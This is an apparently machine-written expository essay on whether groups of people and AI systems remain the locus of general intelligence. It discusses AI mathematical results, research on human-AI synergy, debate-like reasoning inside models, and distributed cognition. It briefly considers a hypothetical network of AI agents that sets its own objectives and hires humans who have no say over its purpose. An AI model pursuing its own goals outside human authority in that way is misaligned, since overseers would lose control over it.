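# Whether groups of people and AI systems can remain where intelligence resides as AI improves

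## What the claim says and the terms it needs

General intelligence is the ability to solve problems across most domains, including unfamiliar ones. Most research on AI safety assumes that general intelligence will arrive as a single machine, as Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues observe in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025). Some researchers instead expect it to belong to a network of people and machines rather than to any one machine in it. Whether they are right, and stay right as the machines improve, affects what people can still add to the work and how well they can oversee it.

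A result from October 2026 makes a good test case. In the 3-SAT problem, a logical formula consists of many short clauses, each joining three variables or their negations with "or". The task is to decide whether some choice of true and false for the variables satisfies every clause. Trying every choice for $n$ variables takes about $2^n$ steps. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least $2^{cn}$ time, for some constant $c > 0$. This is the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and theorists derived many other results about hard problems from it, as Fortnow (2026) recounts in *The Exponential Time Refutation*.

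The hypothesis is false. On 16 October an internal research version of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, found an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of $n$. According to Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), the model wrote 14 million tokens (words or pieces of words) to reach the core algorithm, with "no human input". Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation, and the company published the paper. It cites 92 earlier works, including Stephen Cook's 1971 paper on the complexity of theorem-proving. The website hosting it carries the label "Human understanding: some parts". An OpenAI model independently reached a similar result, and within days Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had posted simpler proofs.

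One can say that the intelligence was in the model, since the search ran without people. One can also say it was in the company, because the model would not have existed without its engineers, or in the whole field of complexity theory, which supplied the question and decades of technique. People who give these different answers could agree on every fact of the case and still disagree about what to count.

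The result was not an isolated case, and readers who picture the chatbots of a few years ago will misjudge much of the evidence on people working with AI. Earlier in October, OpenAI had released 722 manuscripts that solve 372 open problems in mathematics, though *Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026) notes that the AI solved under a tenth of the problems it was given. In 2022, Fortnow thought a machine that could fill in the details of his informal proofs was a distant dream. By November 2026, according to his *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), models were finding the proofs themselves. It is still unknown whether P equals NP, that is, whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Outside mathematics, *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026) lists an AI-driven translation of a 500,000-line codebase from one programming language to another in under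 two weeks, and the discovery of nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel, with draft patches. AI agents, which are systems that take many steps towards a goal with little supervision, did much of this work. Many of the published experiments on human-AI teamwork used far weaker systems, and *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a continuously updated review of such experiments, warns that findings about earlier systems may not apply to newer ones.

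### Three strengths of the claim

The claim that intelligence resides in groups of people and machines has at least three versions, which differ in strength. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) uses language that fits all three within a few pages, so they are worth distinguishing.

In the *already* version, human-AI collectives are a general intelligence today. Taken literally, this is almost trivially true, because any group that includes one capable adult can solve problems across most domains. Tomašev and colleagues face the same problem with a related idea they call patchwork AGI (artificial general intelligence), in which general ability arises from a network of AI agents, none of which has it alone. They grant that including people in the network arguably makes the idea trivial, and conclude that what matters is how large a part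 the people play and how much agency they have. The *already* version is interesting only if the collective can do things that neither its people nor its machines could do without the other.

The *first* version is a forecast that the first general intelligence other than an ordinary human one will be a collective that includes people, rather than a single model or a network of AI agents alone. This could turn out true and soon stop mattering, because a single machine might reach the same level of ability a year later.

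According to the *only* version, the boldest of the three, general intelligence can only ever be collective. A single system that works alone and copes with most domains would seem to refute this, but that depends on what counts as a collective. Evans and colleagues describe the back-and-forth inside one reasoning model's working as a "society of thought", and they treat language models as the stored product of human social life. On that reading, a model running by itself in a data centre is already a society, so the *only* version is almost impossible to refute. But a society of that kind needs no living people. Of the three versions, only this one would guarantee people a lasting place, and only if "collective" means a group that includes living people.

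### The terms

No agreed definition of general intelligence exists. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, sort the competing definitions and find that many assume intelligence belongs to individuals, an assumption they call ontological individualism. Others reject this assumption. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, for example, compares machines with the combined intellect of humanity as well as with single people. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, use the versatility and proficiency of one well-educated adult as their standard and expressly exclude the pooled skills of many people. Genewein and colleagues use a median person as the benchmark for general intelligence but require a superintelligence to outperform large groups of experts.

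The definition at the start of this section applies to groups as well as individuals, because one restricted to individuals would rule out the collective claim regardless of the evidence. Someone who can keep accounts, follow a contract and work out how to mend an unfamiliar pump has general intelligence, while a program that plays only Go does not, however well it plays.

A *human-AI collective* is a set of people and AI systems whose linked work produces a joint result. A translator correcting one model's drafts is a small example, and a whole society can be a large one. *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (2026) places all-human and all-AI networks at opposite ends of one scale. It also cites the established definition of "hybrid intelligence", which requires the combination to achieve better results than people or machines could separately. But a human-AI collective, as defined here,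 may do worse than its best member.

The *locus of intelligence* is the smallest part of a system that can do nearly everything the whole system does. In an accounting firm, the locus is one partner if that partner could do nearly all of the firm's work alone, or the tax specialist and the auditor together if the work needs both. This is a working definition, chosen because people can test it by removing a part and comparing how the rest performs with how the whole system did. It leaves out much of what philosophers have meant by asking where thinking happens. People can also disagree about what counts as "nearly everything", and a system has no single locus if either of two identical models could do the job.

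The test removes people from now on but keeps what they have already done. Human authors wrote the literature behind the 3-SAT algorithm, and that literature remains available without them. So for the narrow task of finding the core algorithm, the locus of intelligence was the model with its computers. For everything Anthropic does, including deciding what to build and paying for the electricity, the locus was almost certainly something much larger. The answer depends on which system and which work one means, and many disputes about where intelligence resides probably arise because people don't specify either.

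*Contribution* is how much worse the joint result would be without a given member. A proofreader who catches the one error that would have ruined a contract contributes a great deal. If a colleague would have caught it anyway, the proofreader contributes almost nothing, despite doing the same work. Similarly, in the 3-SAT case, OpenAI's model would still have refuted the hypothesis without Claude. Finished work is also a poor guide to who contributed what. Fortnow (2026), in *How Will We Judge?*, worries about this in academic hiring, because theorists list authors alphabetically and candidates will word their statements of how AI was used carefully once a job depends on them. He points to a group of theory faculty who want departments to test how thoroughly candidates understand a few chosen papers. That would show what a candidate knows, but not how much worse the paper would have been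 without them.

Two more terms compare people and AI working together with each working alone. *Augmentation* means that people with AI do better than people alone. *Synergy*, which many papers call complementarity, means that they do better than both people alone and AI alone. Suppose a doctor diagnoses 70 cases in 100 correctly, an AI system 85, and the two together 80. This is augmentation without synergy, because the pair does better than the doctor but worse than the AI. If the pair diagnosed 90 correctly, there would be synergy.

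The gap between the two is wide in practice. Vaccaro and colleagues found that across 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, people with AI beat people alone by an average of 0.53 standard deviations of performance. Only 171 of those comparisons included a measurement of the AI working alone, and in these the combination did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, by 0.35 standard deviations. Most of the published comparisons therefore cannot show whether the person improved on the machine. Combining people and machines also does not bring synergy by itself. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) cautions that adding AI to a group does not necessarily make its members' contributions more diverse.

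### Skill, goals and authority

People can contribute different things to a collective, and those who argue about whether people are "still needed" often switch from one to another. People can supply skill or information, such as a proof step or the fact that a patient is allergic to penicillin. They can supply goals and values by saying what is worth doing and what would count as a good result. They can also supply authority, which is the standing to decide, or responsibility, which is liability if the decision is bad.

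Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes a case where a person set the goal and the AI supplied nearly all the skill. A staff member asked a research version of Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeros of a certain function. The attempt failed, but along the way the model improved a long-standing lower bound on the fraction of those zeros that satisfy the hypothesis. Anthropic adds that the model's first response to its finding was sceptical and that it needed "some encouraging prompts" to arrive at the result. These prompts were human input and may have affected the outcome, but they contained no mathematics.

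The division can also be reversed. Tomašev and colleagues imagine a network of AI agents that sets its own objectives and hires human experts for narrow jobs or physical tasks. Those people would supply skill but have no say over the purpose.

Much AI research treats intelligence purely as a means to whatever ends an agent has, but Blili-Hamelin and colleagues point out that one could also count the ability to judge which ends deserve pursuit. On this broader view, someone who only sets a machine's aims still supplies part of the intelligence. Genewein and colleagues consider defining superintelligence as a system that performs virtually the same alone as it does together with a large group of people. They call this the "human obsolescence" definition, and it is close to the test for locus given above. They decide against it, partly because the name is misleading, since even where people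 could add no cognitive work, they would still be needed to get something people find worthwhile from the system. This is a fair point about goals, but it gives no reason to expect that human skill will keep improving the results.

Authority is the easiest of the three to mistake for skill. Suppose a judge who knows no engineering has to rule on why a bridge collapsed. The court appoints an expert, and the judge reads the expert's report, cannot find fault with it, and signs a ruling that adopts all of it. The judge has contributed nothing to the engineering, and any other judge without that training would have reached the same finding. But nobody owes damages until the judge signs, and afterwards an appeal court knows whose decision it is reviewing. The judge's position would be the same if an AI system wrote the report.

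Evans and colleagues make a related point about courtrooms, where the roles of "judge" and "jury" work independently of who fills them. Authority can therefore outlast skill, because the power belongs to the office and the occupant need not understand the case. Some management writers now recommend a similar split between authority and skill at work. *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI* (2026) describes groups of AI agents that divide and coordinate tasks among themselves, and advises organisations to design these groups to fit with human accountability.

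Any test of contribution has to allow for this. If there can be no valid ruling without the judge, a test that removes the judge will make the judge look indispensable to the engineering. The fair comparison keeps the signature and varies only whether the person signing influences the report's conclusions.

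## The argument that the first general intelligence is a collective of people and machines

The idea that all of humanity might share one intelligence is older than the electronic computer. In 1938 the novelist H. G. Wells proposed a "world brain", a constantly updated record of human knowledge that anyone could consult, with full copies in several countries in case of disaster. It would have stored knowledge but left the thinking to its readers. *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, by the philosopher Schneider (2024), traces the idea from Wells to the 1990s, when Francis Heylighen and Ben Goertzel suggested that the internet would join its users into a single information-processing system. Goertzel called this the birth of "an entirely new kind of intelligent organism". Schneider thinks they were too optimistic, because they did not foresee social media bubbles, cyberattacks or the difficulty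 of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend.

Other writers made the idea less mystical. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom defined a collective superintelligence as a system of many smaller intellects that vastly outperforms anything existing today across many very general fields. The smaller intellects could be people, machines or a mixture. Joichi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab, proposed that "extended intelligence", meaning systems that combine people and machines, was a better goal than artificial intelligence. In *Superminds* (2018), Thomas Malone, who later co-wrote the *AutoAnalysis* review, studied groups that act together in ways that seem intelligent, such as companies, markets and democracies, and asked how computers could improve them. Ito and Malone were mostly recommending how to build and use AI, and their advice could be good even if general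 intelligence first appeared in a single machine.

Schneider's own version is an argument about the near future. First, some AI systems become "hyperintelligent", meaning they far exceed people either in every respect or, like savants, in some respects while remaining poor at others. Second, at least one of these systems becomes what she calls a global brain: it spreads through the internet, working with the leading apps and search engines, until it behaves in ways nobody expected from its parts. Third, people connect to it as "d-nodes" (dynamical nodes), meaning they send it information and respond to what it sends back. She concludes that connected people become part of a global brain. In January 2025, she held that the first and third steps were already true and that the second probably would be within five to ten years.

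A person can be a member in this sense while doing very little. Anything that supplies sensory input to the system or computes something for it counts as a node, even a humidity sensor. Schneider thinks social media users are already d-nodes. Their behaviour shapes the feed, which then shapes their beliefs. Removing all of them would leave the system with much less to learn from, but removing any one would make no difference, so each user's contribution is close to zero. Users also have no authority over the system. Schneider mostly fears that people will lose control of their own thinking. She also points out that one app can serve several networks at once, so even specialists may be unable to tell where a network begins and ends. In that case nobody could apply the test for the locus of intelligence, which requires a system with a known boundary.

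### An argument in five steps

Evans and colleagues made the most ambitious recent version of this argument in *Science* in March 2026. They argued against the idea of the "singularity" as a single enormous mind that improves itself until it leaves humanity behind. According to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026), leading AI developers think the singularity has arrived, in the sense that machines have begun to accelerate their own evolution. A large population of machines could also do this, so a singularity in this sense doesn't require a single mind.

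Evans and colleagues do not number their premises, but the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Human intelligence is already collective.
2. Past leaps in intelligence came from new forms of social organisation, and not from better individual brains.
3. Large language models are compressed records of human social life.
4. Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, do better because that working takes the form of a debate.
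5. So the next leap will come from a mixed society of people and AI systems.

Only the fifth step, the conclusion, gives living people a part in what comes next. The other four could all be true without it.

### Human history as evidence

The first premise is partly a choice about what to count as intelligence. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call intelligence a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates, so people with different values will define it differently. Disability advocates, for instance, object that standard intelligence tests ignore what disabled people can do within a wider social setting.

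The premise is also ambiguous, because "collective" can describe where intelligence comes from or how people use it. A surgeon alone at a polar station can treat an infected wound with skills that came from dozens of teachers and centuries of medicine. Her intelligence is collective in origin, but she is using it by herself. The example from Evans and colleagues is about use. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand what they did for the wider economy, and the accounting system was "functionally more intelligent than he was". Edwin Hutchins's work on distributed cognition and the philosophical idea of the extended mind would count the scribe's clay tablets as part of the thinking too. Human intelligence is collective in both senses. A language model's intelligence is collective in origin, but that tells us little about who will belong to a future society of minds, because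 the model can work without the people it learned from.

Evans and colleagues support the second premise with a short history. Primate intelligence grew with the size of social groups, language let knowledge build up over generations, and writing, law and bureaucracy let institutions coordinate for longer than any member's lifetime. The primate example fits the premise badly. For it they cite Robin Dunbar's social brain hypothesis, according to which life in larger groups favoured larger brains. That is an improvement in individual brains, though it has a social cause.

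The later examples fit better, but they may not apply to machines. Genewein and colleagues distinguish three ways in which an intelligence can improve itself: changes to its basic design, as in genetic evolution; an accumulating stock of knowledge and tools, as in culture; and division of labour. They stress that division of labour is separate from culture. Einstein could not have derived general relativity if he had needed to farm or hunt to survive, whatever books he owned. People relied on culture and division of labour in recent history because genetic evolution is slow. But developers can rewrite the designs of AI systems quickly and in detail, and increasingly the systems can do so themselves. The historical pattern may therefore reflect a limit on living things rather than a law about intelligence.

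The third premise was a good description of the first large language models, which learned mostly by predicting human text, but it is becoming less accurate. Genewein and colleagues report that later stages of training, often on artificial tasks with automatic rewards, have started to use more computing than general training on text. A system can also learn a great deal from data it generates itself, as AlphaZero did when it reached superhuman strength at chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. Developers have a reason to look beyond human writing, because the supply of high-quality text may run out later this decade.

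AI systems might, however, continue to need people. Models that train naively on their own output tend to stop improving or even get worse. Genewein and colleagues also describe a possible "abstraction barrier": systems that learn mainly from human concepts may be unable to form new ones from raw data. If this barrier is real, AI systems would still need people to supply new concepts, which is the kind of lasting contribution the conclusion requires. The recent mathematical results do not rule out the barrier, since a new proof may need no new concepts. But nobody knows whether it exists, and Genewein and colleagues think large groups of AI systems might get far beyond human level even if it holds back each system individually.

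### Debates inside a single model

The evidence for the fourth premise comes from experiments that two of the three essayists helped run. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026) compares the written reasoning of two models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, on 8,262 problems from logic, mathematics, science and other fields with the output of ordinary chat models. For each reasoning model, these included a chat model built on the same base but not trained to reason. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, counted the questions that were posed and then answered in the text, shifts of perspective, conflicts between perspectives, and reconciliations.

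The reasoning models did this far more often. Controlling for length, DeepSeek-R1's working was 35 percentage points more likely than its sibling's to contain a question and answer, and 21 points more likely to contain a shift of perspective. For QwQ-32B, the gaps were 46 and 38 points. On one chemistry problem, DeepSeek-R1 interrupted itself with "But here, it's cyclohexa-1,3-diene, not benzene", while its sibling went straight on to a wrong answer. This behaviour was also more common on harder problems.

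Kim and colleagues tested their judge on 1,196 human debates with the speakers' names hidden. It matched words to the right speaker 82% of the time with two speakers and 69% with four. However, every debate had at least two speakers, so the test doesn't measure how often the judge finds several voices in a text that has only one.

Counting alone cannot show that the conversation helps, so Kim and colleagues also intervened. They took a much smaller model, trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, and used a tool that separates a network's internal activity into thousands of features, each of which tends to be active in recognisable contexts. One feature was active on words such as "Oh!" that mark surprise or realisation in conversation. They varied the strength of this feature while the model played Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30,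 3 and 4 can be combined to reach 32 as $(30 - 25 + 3) \times 4$. Strengthening the feature raised accuracy over 1,024 puzzles from 27.1% to 54.8%, while suppressing it lowered accuracy to 23.8%.

In a last set of experiments, Kim and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen-2.5-3B, with rewards for correct Countdown answers and tidy formatting, but not for any style of reasoning. Questions and conflicts between perspectives still became more frequent as its accuracy rose from almost nothing to about 58%. They also compared models first trained on worked solutions written as dialogues with models first trained on solutions to the same problems written as monologues. After 40 steps of further training, the Qwen model trained on dialogues had reached 38% accuracy and the one trained on monologues 28%. The gap was wider for a small Llama model, at 40% against 18% after 150 steps.

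These striking results support less than Evans and colleagues take from them. They write that conversational structure "causally accounts for" the advantage of models like DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B on hard reasoning. But the interventions were on much smaller models, mostly on one arithmetic puzzle, and the evidence about the two large models is correlational. The steering result also depends heavily on the choice of feature. Strengthening the "Oh!" feature improved accuracy by almost 28 points, but strengthening a random conversational feature improved it by only about 4 points more than strengthening a random feature of another kind. Strengthening the "Oh!" feature also made the model check its results far more often. Perhaps the checking produced much of the gain, and the model checks in a conversational style because people often write that way when they catch a mistake.

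*Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (Herrmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) gives more reason for caution about the voices. The study identified directions in the internal activity of four models that corresponded to eight roles, such as planner, explorer and verifier, and tracked them as the models reasoned. The roles overlapped so much that they amounted to only two to four independent directions. Activity along them helped predict whether an answer would be right, but random directions predicted this about as well. Strengthening selected roles at selected moments improved three of the models and cut the accuracy of the fourth from 53% to 38.5%. The study did not repeat the earlier experiments, however, and its eight roles may have been the wrong ones. Kim and colleagues decline to say whether a model's reasoning is a discussion among simulated people or one mind's simulation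 of such a discussion.

Even if the fourth premise is entirely correct, it may count against the conclusion. People usually need someone else to attack their reasoning, because most of us are poor critics of our own arguments. If one model can produce the argument, the attack and the reconciliation, it can conduct the debate without people.

The first general intelligence may not even need several models. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) compared single models with teams of AI agents on questions that require linking several facts, with the same limit on thinking tokens for both. With 500 tokens, single models answered 39% correctly on average, and the best kind of team, a pair of debaters, answered 38%. With only 100 tokens, the debaters led by 37% to 29%, but Tran and Kiela discount this result because models hardly reason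 at all with so few tokens. They conclude that many of the gains reported for teams came from extra computing.

Tran and Kiela also offer a mathematical explanation. Let $Y$ be the correct answer, $C$ everything the single model has in front of it, and $M$ the messages that members of a team pass on after reading $C$. The messages depend only on $C$, so they cannot contain more information about the answer than $C$ does:

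$$I(Y;C) \geq I(Y;M)$$

Here $I$ measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Splitting the work among agents with the same information creates no new information, but a team can still outperform a single model in practice if that model makes poor use of a long or confusing text.

The inequality does not rule out help from a colleague who knows something that is not in $C$. An engineer who heard a pump rattle this morning may have information that no amount of debate among the models could produce. A colleague who reasons differently might also help by making better use of the information already in $C$. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models (2026)* describes an AI round table whose performance depended critically on its members running on different underlying models. So there can be good reasons to have a society of minds, but a different model or a microphone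 on the pump might help as much as a person would.

### From a social intelligence to a society with people in it

Evans and colleagues move from "intelligence is social" to "these systems will be hybrid" in one sentence. Much of their support for the second claim describes current practice, in which one person may direct many AI agents and one AI system may serve many people, combinations they call "centaurs". They also write that "humans remain in the loop", and defend this with the principle behind the American constitution that no concentration of power should regulate itself. That principle is a good reason for people to keep authority over AI, but it would apply just as well if people added nothing to the quality of the answers.

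They expect eight billion people to interact with hundreds of billions and eventually trillions of AI agents, and write that "most of those minds will be non-biological". With eight trillion agents, people would be about one in a thousand. A small minority can be indispensable, as pilots are on a full aircraft, but the essayists do not explain what would make people indispensable here. No people are involved in their own example of growth, in which an agent that meets a hard problem makes copies of itself, gives each a part of the work, and combines the results. Their preferred approach to safety, "institutional alignment", also reserves no role for a person, because it relies on roles that work whoever fills them.

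The system of accounts was more intelligent than the scribe who kept it, but it depended on him because nothing else could press the marks into clay. Accounting has since become far more powerful, and people no longer need to write down most of the entries, so the collective has stayed intelligent while its members have changed.

Genewein and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, describe a collective that fits the social picture very well but contains no people. It is one of four routes they consider from human-level AI to superintelligence. AI agents, each about as capable as a person, form automated companies or trade in markets, and together they solve problems that none could solve alone. In some respects they would find cooperation easier than people do. Human organisations need layers of management partly because people take in and pass on information slowly, whereas an AI chief executive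 could talk to every employee. Copies of one agent could also share what each had learned. A person in such a company would slow communication, and Genewein and colleagues list differences in bandwidth as a problem for groups that mix people and AI. The patchwork AGI of Tomašev and colleagues is a similar collective, made of less capable agents.

All-machine collectives may turn out badly or never appear. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows whether many copies of the same model gain anything except speed from working together. Today's groups of agents benefit mostly from working in parallel, and their specialisation is often superficial. If the copies share blind spots, a different sort of mind could be very valuable, and people might provide it. That would be an argument for a mixed society, but it depends on how human errors differ from those of machines, which we cannot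 learn from the history of writing and bureaucracy. As things stand, the first four premises support the all-machine collective at least as much as the mixed one.

### Two objections

Petter Holme, who calls James Evans and his colleagues his greatest role models, doubts that the social picture of intelligence predicts progress. In *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future*, he points out that groups also make people stupider, as in the public debate about AI and the diminishing returns of academic science. He raises the possibility that past generations had more collective intelligence than collective stupidity, which produced the knowledge that AI systems now learn from, and that the two have since come into balance. In that case, neither people nor AI agents would get much further. His main advice is to stop arguing from analogies with human society, including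 his own. He adds that it is hard to trust promises of breakthroughs from people with a stake in them (all three essayists have posts at Google).

The best reply is that a group's stupidity depends on how its members work together, which can change. Evans and colleagues want designers to borrow hierarchy, specialisation and structured disagreement from groups that work well, and they never claim that more agents automatically means more intelligence. Diminishing returns in science are also weak evidence of stupidity, because later discoveries may be harder. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that keeping up the historical rate of progress in computer chips takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s, and those researchers did keep it up for decades. The mathematical discoveries of autumn 2026 are strong evidence that AI had not hit a wall by then, at least in mathematics.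 But they do little to support the case for a mixed society, since models found the central ideas in some of them without human help. Holme's warning about analogies still stands, especially for the second premise.

The other objection is that the claim is trivially true. Humanity as a whole has always outperformed any individual, so the greatest intelligence has always belonged to a group. Adding AI seems to make the claim even more obvious, because if people can always step aside and let the best AI system do the work, then people and AI together can never do worse than AI alone. Genewein and colleagues notice a similar problem with definitions of superintelligence, since people could in principle match a superintelligence at any task by first building one and then asking it.

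One answer is that people often don't step aside, as the average lack of synergy in the *AutoAnalysis* review suggests, so a claim that the combination does better can fail. A more general answer is to set a fixed standard for the collective to beat. Bostrom's definition measures a collective superintelligence against what exists today. Genewein and colleagues require a superintelligence to outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who have ten years and only the technology of 2010. The claim that some collective of people and machines will be the first to meet a standard like this is substantial. The collective should also be compared with the same machines without the people, because it could meet the standard while its human members did nothing useful.

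### The version that survives

The claim that *only* a collective can be a general intelligence does not secure a role for people, since the collective could be the society inside a reasoning model, which has no human members. A collective of people and machines could still be the *first* general intelligence, but nothing in the five steps makes this more likely than an all-machine collective being first. Which comes first may depend on how demanding the definition of general intelligence is.

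Only the most modest version of the argument survives, which is that human-AI collectives are already a general intelligence. This has to mean more than that the group includes a capable adult, and for large undertakings it does. No theorist had managed to refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and the model that refuted it could not have built its own data centre or paid for its own training, so the result needed both people and machines. This is true in 2026, but it will stop being true if AI systems become able to do the people's part as well.

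## How thinking is shared among people and tools, and what makes groups intelligent

Distributed cognition is the view that thinking can be the work of a whole system of people, tools and records, such as a Sumerian scribe and his clay tablets. The best-known evidence comes from the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins, who worked for a US Navy laboratory in San Diego and went to sea in the 1980s to study how sailors think on the job. In *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), he recalls that he meant to study individuals and saw only after his first period at sea how much of the thinking was spread across the team.

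### How a ship finds its position

Near land, the crew of the helicopter carrier that Hutchins calls the *Palau* plotted its position about every three minutes, in a routine described in *Review Symposium* (Keller and Bazerman, 1996). A sailor on the side of the bridge finds a landmark, say a tower, through a telescopic sight that also shows its compass direction. The sailor reads 237 degrees and speaks the three digits into an intercom. A recorder writes them in a log and repeats them aloud. The plotter then sets the angle on a tool like a protractor and draws a line on the chart through the tower. The ship must be somewhere on that line, and its position is the point where the line meets those drawn from two other landmarks.

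The crew read the direction of the tower through a sight, say it aloud as a number, write it in a log, set it as an angle on a tool and draw it as a pencil line. Blomberg, in *Do socio-technical systems cognise?*, quotes Hutchins's remark that "each transformation is a trivial task for the person who performs it". Done in the right order, the steps compute the ship's position. Up to ten people take part, and none of them is aware of everything that is going on.

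In *Learning from Error*, Seifert and Hutchins watched navigation teams on several ships and found that they made surprisingly many mistakes but caught nearly all of them before anyone outside the team could notice. One reason is that the teams take three bearings, although two are enough to fix a position. The lines from three good bearings form a small triangle on the chart, and a bad bearing makes the triangle larger. Another reason is that sailors begin by taking bearings and later move on to recording and plotting, so whoever receives a bad number has usually done the job that produced it and can guess what went wrong.

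On the open sea, however, one person usually does all the navigation. The navy adds a team near port because the work there can exceed what one person can manage. Micronesian navigators work without charts, finding their way by the stars and by islands along the route, some of which are beyond the horizon or even imaginary. Hutchins treats the navy's and the Micronesians' methods as different ways of solving the same problem. So even in the study that did most to establish distributed cognition, navigation could be done with very different numbers of people and kinds of tools.

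### How a cockpit remembers

In *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds*, Hutchins later followed a few numbers through the cockpit of a McDonnell Douglas MD-80, a mid-sized airliner, as it came in to land. An airliner's wing is shaped for fast flight and gives too little lift at low speed, so as the plane slows, the crew must extend slats and flaps, which are movable panels at the front and back of the wing. Each setting has a minimum safe speed, below which the plane may stall. Extending the panels too early strains them, so the crew need to know the speeds fairly exactly. The speeds also depend on the plane's weight, which falls as it burns fuel.

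Suppose a cockpit display shows that the plane weighs 121,600 pounds. One pilot opens a booklet to the card for 122,000 pounds, which gives 227 knots as the minimum speed with the wing panels fully retracted. The pilot reads the number aloud, and both pilots slide a pointer, called a speed bug, to 227 on the rim of their airspeed dials. They do this about half an hour before landing, while they have time. Later, as the needle nears the pointer, the pilot who is flying calls "Flaps 0". The other pilot moves a handle to the matching label, and the slats extend.

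By then neither pilot has to remember that the number was 227. Without the speed bug, they would have to recall the speed, read the dial and compare the two. With it, they only need to see whether the needle is close to the bug. Hutchins therefore objects to calling the bug a memory aid. The pilots' memories are no better than before, but they are now one part of a larger system that does the remembering.

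Pilots also use the airspeed indicator in a way that nobody planned. An orange pointer inside the dial marks the target speed for the final approach, and its base is about ten knots wide. A pilot who has to report any deviation of more than five knots can check whether the needle is touching the base. An engineer told Hutchins that the specifications for the indicator on two Boeing models did not state this width.

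It is less clear whether the cockpit literally remembers anything. Blomberg separates two claims that Hutchins's work tends to treat as one. The first is that a team with its instruments carries out a computation, which even many critics of distributed cognition accept. The second, which is much more contentious, is that the team is itself a kind of agent that can perceive, reason and have goals. A person can accept the first claim without the second, and only the first matters for whether a group can solve problems that its members could not solve alone.

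### Otto's notebook

Hutchins studied teams with no single person at their centre, whereas the philosophical theory of the extended mind starts with one person and asks how far that person's mind reaches. *The Extended Mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) begins with the computer game Tetris, in which players turn falling shapes to fit them into gaps. Imagining the turn takes about a second, while choosing and pressing the button that turns the shape on the screen takes about 0.3 seconds. Players often press the button to find out whether a shape will fit, so the button helps them think as well as act. If an implant in the brain turned the shape, we would probably call this part of the player's thinking, and Clark and Chalmers see no good reason to treat the button differently.

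They generalise this into what philosophers call the parity principle. When something outside the head does a job we would readily call thinking if it were done inside the head, it is part of the thinking.

Their main example is about memory. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He hears about the same exhibition, looks up the address in his notebook, and goes to 53rd Street. We would say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it. Clark and Chalmers argue that we should say the same of Otto, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her. If he had written down 51st Street by mistake, he would have had a different belief, even if everything inside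 his head were the same.

Clark and Chalmers count Otto's notebook as part of his mind because of how he uses it. He consults it whenever it is relevant, finds what he needs easily, and automatically accepts what he reads there. He also put the information there because he had once accepted it, although they are less sure that this last condition is necessary. They allow that another person could play the same part as the notebook, and give the example of Nell Wooden, whose husband, a basketball coach, could rarely remember a name and relied on her to recognise people in hotel lobbies. The more automatically Otto accepts what he reads, the stronger the case for treating the notebook as part of his mind, but the less likely he is to notice a wrong entry.

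Adams and Aizawa, in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, think the whole argument rests on the mistake of treating whatever is connected to a process as part of it. They caricature Clark as saying that a pencil thought that 2 + 2 = 4 because it was "coupled to the mathematician". The nerves that make a muscle contract are closely connected to the muscle but are not part of it. Likewise, Otto's notebook could affect his thinking without being part of it. Showing that it is part would require an account of what makes a process thinking. Adams and Aizawa propose that thinking must involve states with a meaning of their own, whereas the words in a notebook mean something only because people agree on it. They admit that psychology has no established theory of what thinking is.

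Clark's reply, *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind* (2006), points out that no single neuron thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 either, even when connected to a brain, yet neurons are plainly parts of a system that thinks. It does not follow from the absurdity of a thinking pencil that a pencil can't be part of such a system. This answers the joke, but it doesn't meet the demand for a way to tell the parts of a thinking system from the things that merely affect it.

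Adams and Aizawa's evidence is also dated. They argue that brains can handle language, recognise faces in varied conditions and drive cars, while devices such as personal computers and mobile phones cannot, because brains process information differently. Computers now do all three. They may still do so differently from brains, but it is now harder to use what they can't do as evidence that what they do isn't thinking.

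The test for contribution gives the same result whether Otto's notebook was part of his mind or only a tool, because he doesn't reach the museum without it. But the warning about connection also applies to people. A manager who receives a copy of every message between two AI agents is connected to their work, but that alone is no reason to think the manager contributes to it.

### Knowing who knows what

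Nell Wooden is an example of what the psychologist Daniel Wegner called transactive memory. In the 1980s Wegner proposed that couples and teams remember more than their members do separately because each person keeps track of what the others know. If one partner handles the tax papers and the other the children's vaccinations, each needs to remember only their own details and whom to ask about the rest.

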